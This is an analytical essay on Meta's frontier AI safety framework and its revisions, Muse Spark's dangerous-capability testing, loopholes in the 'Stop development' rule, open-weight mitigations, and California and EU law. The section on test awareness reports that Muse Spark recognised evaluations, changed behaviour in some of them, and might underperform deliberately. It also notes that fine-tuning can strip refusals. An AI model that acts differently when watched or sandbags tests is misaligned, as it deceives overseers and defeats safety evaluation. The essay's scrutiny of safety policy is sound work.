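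Some of Muse Spark's ability probably still went unmeasured. On CyberGym, version 1.1 rarely used a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs, but it succeeded in 73% of attempts when it used one and 57% when it didn't. The tasks may have differed, so the debugger may not explain the whole gap. Meta blamed "the model's own inconsistent use of available tools rather than a capability limitation". But an attacker could tell the model to use a debugger, and this looks like the kind of easily fixed failure that Meta had promised to look for.

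Meta ran no new hacking tests on Contemplating. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is a good one: people could use the model only through a chat window, without the tools that hacking requires. The second is that running several copies would not help much "for a given token budget", meaning the same amount of text read and written. But Contemplating uses substantially more computing power than Muse Spark, and Meta had found in April that the token budget affected hacking scores more than any other limit it examined. Contemplating could therefore still have been better at hacking in practice.

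#### Whether the model knew it was being tested

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do.

Meta followed up with its own tests, in which Muse Spark voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public tests but only 2.0% from Meta's private ones. Meta found signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three measured dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to release the model. Meta also found too little evidence to conclude that the model was deliberately underperforming on the dangerous-capability tests, but acknowledged that a sophisticated enough model could make its results look credible while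 underperforming.

Meta put Apollo's unflattering finding on the first page of its full safety report. *Introducing Muse Spark* is dated 8 April 2026, and the report followed on 28 April, so people had been using the model for almost three weeks before they could read the detailed results. Version 2 requires only that Meta publish such reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment".

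## What would stop Meta releasing or developing a dangerous model

Testing a model is of little use unless a bad result changes what the company does. Stein-Perlman read Meta as "mostly saying" that it won't release the weights of a dangerous model, and that any such model it offers through an API (which lets other people's software use a model on Meta's servers) will be fairly resistant to jailbreaks.

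The first half of Stein-Perlman's claim follows from the framework, in which Meta wrote that it would not release a High model externally. The second half is his inference, because none of the three kinds of release Meta listed (use inside the company or its products, access for a few trusted partners, and open publication) clearly describes a public API. It is a reasonable inference, since Meta would have to reduce a High model's risk to moderate before offering it to anyone outside. If Meta ran the model on its own servers, it would probably do that with refusals and filters, which are useless if people can easily get around them.

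Meta had promoted open-source AI hard, so the Center for AI Policy found it "refreshing" that the company accepted that some models may be too dangerous to release.

### How Meta could avoid "Stop development"

Stein-Perlman's main objection was that Meta never has to apply its strictest rule, because it classes a model as Critical only if it cannot mitigate the model's risk "in the proposed deployment context". Meta proposes that context, so it can change it until the risk becomes manageable.

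Suppose Meta trains a model that cheaply finds and exploits software flaws that would take expert teams three months to find, and no other model can do this. Meta plans to publish the weights. It could not supervise the copies, so the model is Critical. Meta then decides instead that only 300 of its own engineers will use the model, to check Meta's code on servers that log every request. The risk in that context may well be manageable. The model is no longer Critical and Meta can go on training it, although the model has not changed.

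Meta could also point out that a version of the model that refused every question about computer security and ran only on Meta's servers would be safe. Programmers would have little use for that version, and Meta might never build it. But Stein-Perlman argued that Meta could avoid the rule merely by observing that such mitigations exist.

In Meta's defense, a model that few people can use may be safer. Meta's 2025 scenarios all involve people misusing a model, and restricting access removes most of that danger. If Meta had to freeze a model that only its security engineers used, it would also lose a good way of finding flaws before attackers did.

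This reply leaves out theft. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without the logs or the restrictions, so those safeguards depend on Meta keeping its servers secure. The reply also depends on the deployment plan staying the same. Once Meta has paid to train the model, it has a reason to let more people use it, first in another team and later outside the company. Meta's risk assessments take the planned release into account, so a wider release should need a new assessment. But by then the model would already exist and could be stolen, a risk that stopping development earlier might have prevented.

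Stein-Perlman compared Meta's rule with OpenAI's condition for stopping development. He had summarised the OpenAI policy then in force, a December 2023 "beta", in *OpenAI preparedness framework*. If a model still scored Critical after mitigations, OpenAI would stop developing it until further mitigations lowered its score to High. Both companies made stopping depend on the risk that remained after mitigations, so either could avoid stopping if its mitigations were strong enough.

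OpenAI's rule was somewhat harder to avoid, however. OpenAI planned to test models both before and after mitigation, so it would have had to build the safeguards, not just point out that they were possible. In April 2025 it replaced the beta with a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards for a Critical model during development "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI could therefore not avoid the requirement by promising to keep the model in-house.

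### Which mitigations work on open weights

An early copy of Stein-Perlman's post said there were "No details on mitigations". In the current version, he calls the mitigations "not promising" where Meta gives details. That is fairer, since Meta does list examples, but it lists only four and doesn't say how well any of them has to work. They also work much less well once a model's weights are public.

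Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a downloaded copy keeps that training, but whoever downloads it can remove the refusals by training the model further. Misuse filters are separate from the model and check its inputs and outputs. Meta can run them on its own servers, but someone with a downloaded copy can leave them off.

Sanctions screening and geogating, which block users by identity or location, can control who downloads the weights from an official site, but anyone who has a copy can pass it on. Staged release, which gives a few people access first, is more useful. If those people find and fix software flaws before the full release, the fixes remain in place afterwards. Staged release helps less with biological weapons, which may have no equivalent of a patch, and it gives Meta no control after the full release.

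If Meta applied its rules strictly, it would find it very hard to publish a High model's weights, because these weak mitigations would rarely bring the risk down to moderate. This supports Stein-Perlman's reading of the release rule. It also makes the rule's effect depend heavily on how honestly Meta judges whether its mitigations are enough.

### Provisions Stein-Perlman did not discuss

Stein-Perlman doesn't discuss several other parts of the framework that give Meta room to proceed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, covered some of them in a much longer review that week. He said he was giving Meta no benefit of the doubt, but he thought having a policy was better than not having one. He also acknowledged that Meta had committed to stopping development if it couldn't meet its own guidelines.

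One provision lets Meta lower a model's rating from Critical to High after rewriting the framework. If Meta finds another barrier to the catastrophe while development is on hold, it adds a scenario for that barrier and tests the model again. For example, Meta might decide that an attacker who can find zero-day flaws still needs to move through a company's network undetected. If the model can't help with that, Meta can lower its rating to High and resume development.

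Mowshowitz objected that a barrier that exists today may disappear while a released model is still in circulation. "You need to plan for what barriers will remain in place," he wrote. Meta still can't release a High model without mitigations, so his objection matters less when a model is reclassified than it would if Meta later relied on the same barrier to justify publishing the weights.

Meta also promises to protect a Critical model from theft by hackers, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A commenter on Mowshowitz's review thought this amounted to "We'll do this if it's in our interest", and asked whether policies with such disclaimers fulfilled the Seoul commitments. The technical condition is easy to defend, since no company can promise to keep out every government's hackers, but the commercial condition is harder to defend because it lets Meta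 keep a model that it considers too expensive to protect. Oddly, Meta attached neither condition to its security promise for High models, so the wording is weaker for the more dangerous level.

Meta also said it would weigh benefits against risks for any model below Critical. Mowshowitz thought this undermined the purpose of a framework, which is to decide on precautions before a developer has a finished model and is tempted to release it. The provision doesn't explicitly cancel the ban on releasing High models. But Meta wrote that it wanted mitigations that address significant risks "without also eliminating the benefits". This creates a problem with the second way of avoiding "Stop development", because Meta could point to a mitigation that cripples the model to show that its risk is manageable, then look for a milder one when it wanted to release the model.

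Meta's leadership team had the final say on releases. Meta gave no outsider a veto and did not mention its board in the framework. Stein-Perlman said that under OpenAI's beta policy, the board would be kept informed and could overrule the company's leaders.

### How version 2 changed the rules

The labels in version 2 sound much weaker than the old ones, but Meta changed the rules behind them in both directions.

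| | 2025 framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a High model | Only after mitigations reduce the risk to moderate | The same, but Meta must define, implement and validate the mitigations |
| Access to a High model | A core research team | "Heightened access controls" |
| Developing a Critical model | Pause, look for other barriers, and stop if there are none and mitigations are inadequate | Continue only with validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
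| Access to a Critical model | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls", as far as is feasible and commercially practicable |

Version 2 addresses much of Stein-Perlman's main objection, because a model can now be Critical if developing it further is dangerous, whatever Meta plans to do with it afterwards. For chemical and biological risks, Meta says this includes danger from stolen weights, use inside the company and the model acting on its own. In the earlier example, limiting the model to 300 engineers would no longer be enough, and Meta would also have to build and check its safeguards before continuing development.

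The other route to Critical, the "uniquely enable" test, still has the old loophole because it depends on the deployment that Meta proposes. Meta also kept the "commercially practicable" condition and the section on weighing benefits. It dropped the procedure under which adding a new barrier could move a Critical model down to High.

Meta now gives an example of what it would count as adequate robustness to jailbreaks. On the biosecurity test with the 80% pass mark, the mark falls to 40% when testers use typical attacks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to more than half the requests in those attacks. Meta says it may raise the pass marks for more dangerous models, but 40% is low for the "decent" robustness that Stein-Perlman expected.

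For models with open weights, Meta promises to consider attackers who can train the model further. This is the right test, and it is hard to pass just by training a model to refuse harmful requests.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers listed Meta among the companies that weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. Meta removed the explicit pause from its table, but it still says it will continue developing a Critical model only once its risk assessments are complete and its safeguards work. Keeping that commitment would still require Meta to pause in many cases. The two executives who assign the risk levels, and now also approve releases, decide whether Meta keeps it.

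### What the law requires

When Meta published its first framework, nobody could penalise it for breaking the Seoul commitments behind the framework. California changed this with Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must now "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (official digest, carried by CalMatters). A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state's Attorney General enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation*, 2025).

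The law defines a large frontier developer as a company that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Meta's revenue is far above that threshold. Version 2 of its framework uses the same 10^26 figure as one criterion for which models it covers, so Meta very probably falls under the law.

This gives Meta's promises some legal force, but the law lets Meta set its own danger thresholds. A prosecutor could act if Meta released a High model with no mitigations. It would be much harder to show that Meta had broken a promise to do what is "commercially practicable", or had wrongly decided that a model was not a "material factor" in an attack. Meta can also rewrite the framework, though it promises to publish a justification when it does. If Meta relied on the 2025 text to comply with the law, its "Stop development"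 commitment had legal backing for just over three months before version 2 replaced that text.

The maximum penalty of $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025) is small for a company of Meta's size. Bad publicity from a prosecution might worry Meta more. California was still working out its approach to enforcement in November 2026, when Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the state's choices would affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

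European law carries a much larger threat. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover, which for Meta would be billions of dollars, and can require assessments before release (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Open-source models are exempt from some documentation rules, but not if they pose systemic risks. Meta has refused to sign the code of practice that accompanies these rules.

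### Which weights Meta publishes now

Meta no longer routinely publishes the weights of its strongest models. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of smaller models trained from Muse Spark, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In an essay accompanying the launch, Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

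By the time Meta kept that promise on 15 October, it had stronger models. Muse Spark 1.3 came out in early September, when *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) described it as Meta's most powerful model yet. Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, and Meta has kept it closed. Kitson reported that Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta from Scale AI to work on its superintelligence effort, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. In February 2025, by contrast, Meta had said that open sourcing AI "is not optional".

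A model can be too dangerous to publish even if Meta keeps a better one closed. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open, the model Meta released in October, is version 1.2. Meta had rated version 1.1 High for chemical and biological risk before mitigations, and could not rule out High for cyber risk. Version 1.2 is newer and probably at least as capable. If so, Meta has published the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, which Stein-Perlman thought it had promised not to do.

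The rules allow this if mitigations reduce the risk enough. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training because of the open weights, and that the model met the thresholds for release. It cited a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which is not the name of version 2, so Meta may have changed its rules again. The announcement does not give the model's risk level before mitigations or explain how well the safety training holds up if users train the model further.

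That last question is important because Meta made further training easy by releasing the model with software for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. People can run the model on two high-end Apple desktop computers, without the filters that protect Meta's own products. Blocking users by location will not help much either, and Wang expects developers in China to use the model.

Meta published detailed test results with the model's weights and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". If outside experts find a serious problem in that report, Meta cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, though it can correct its next model.
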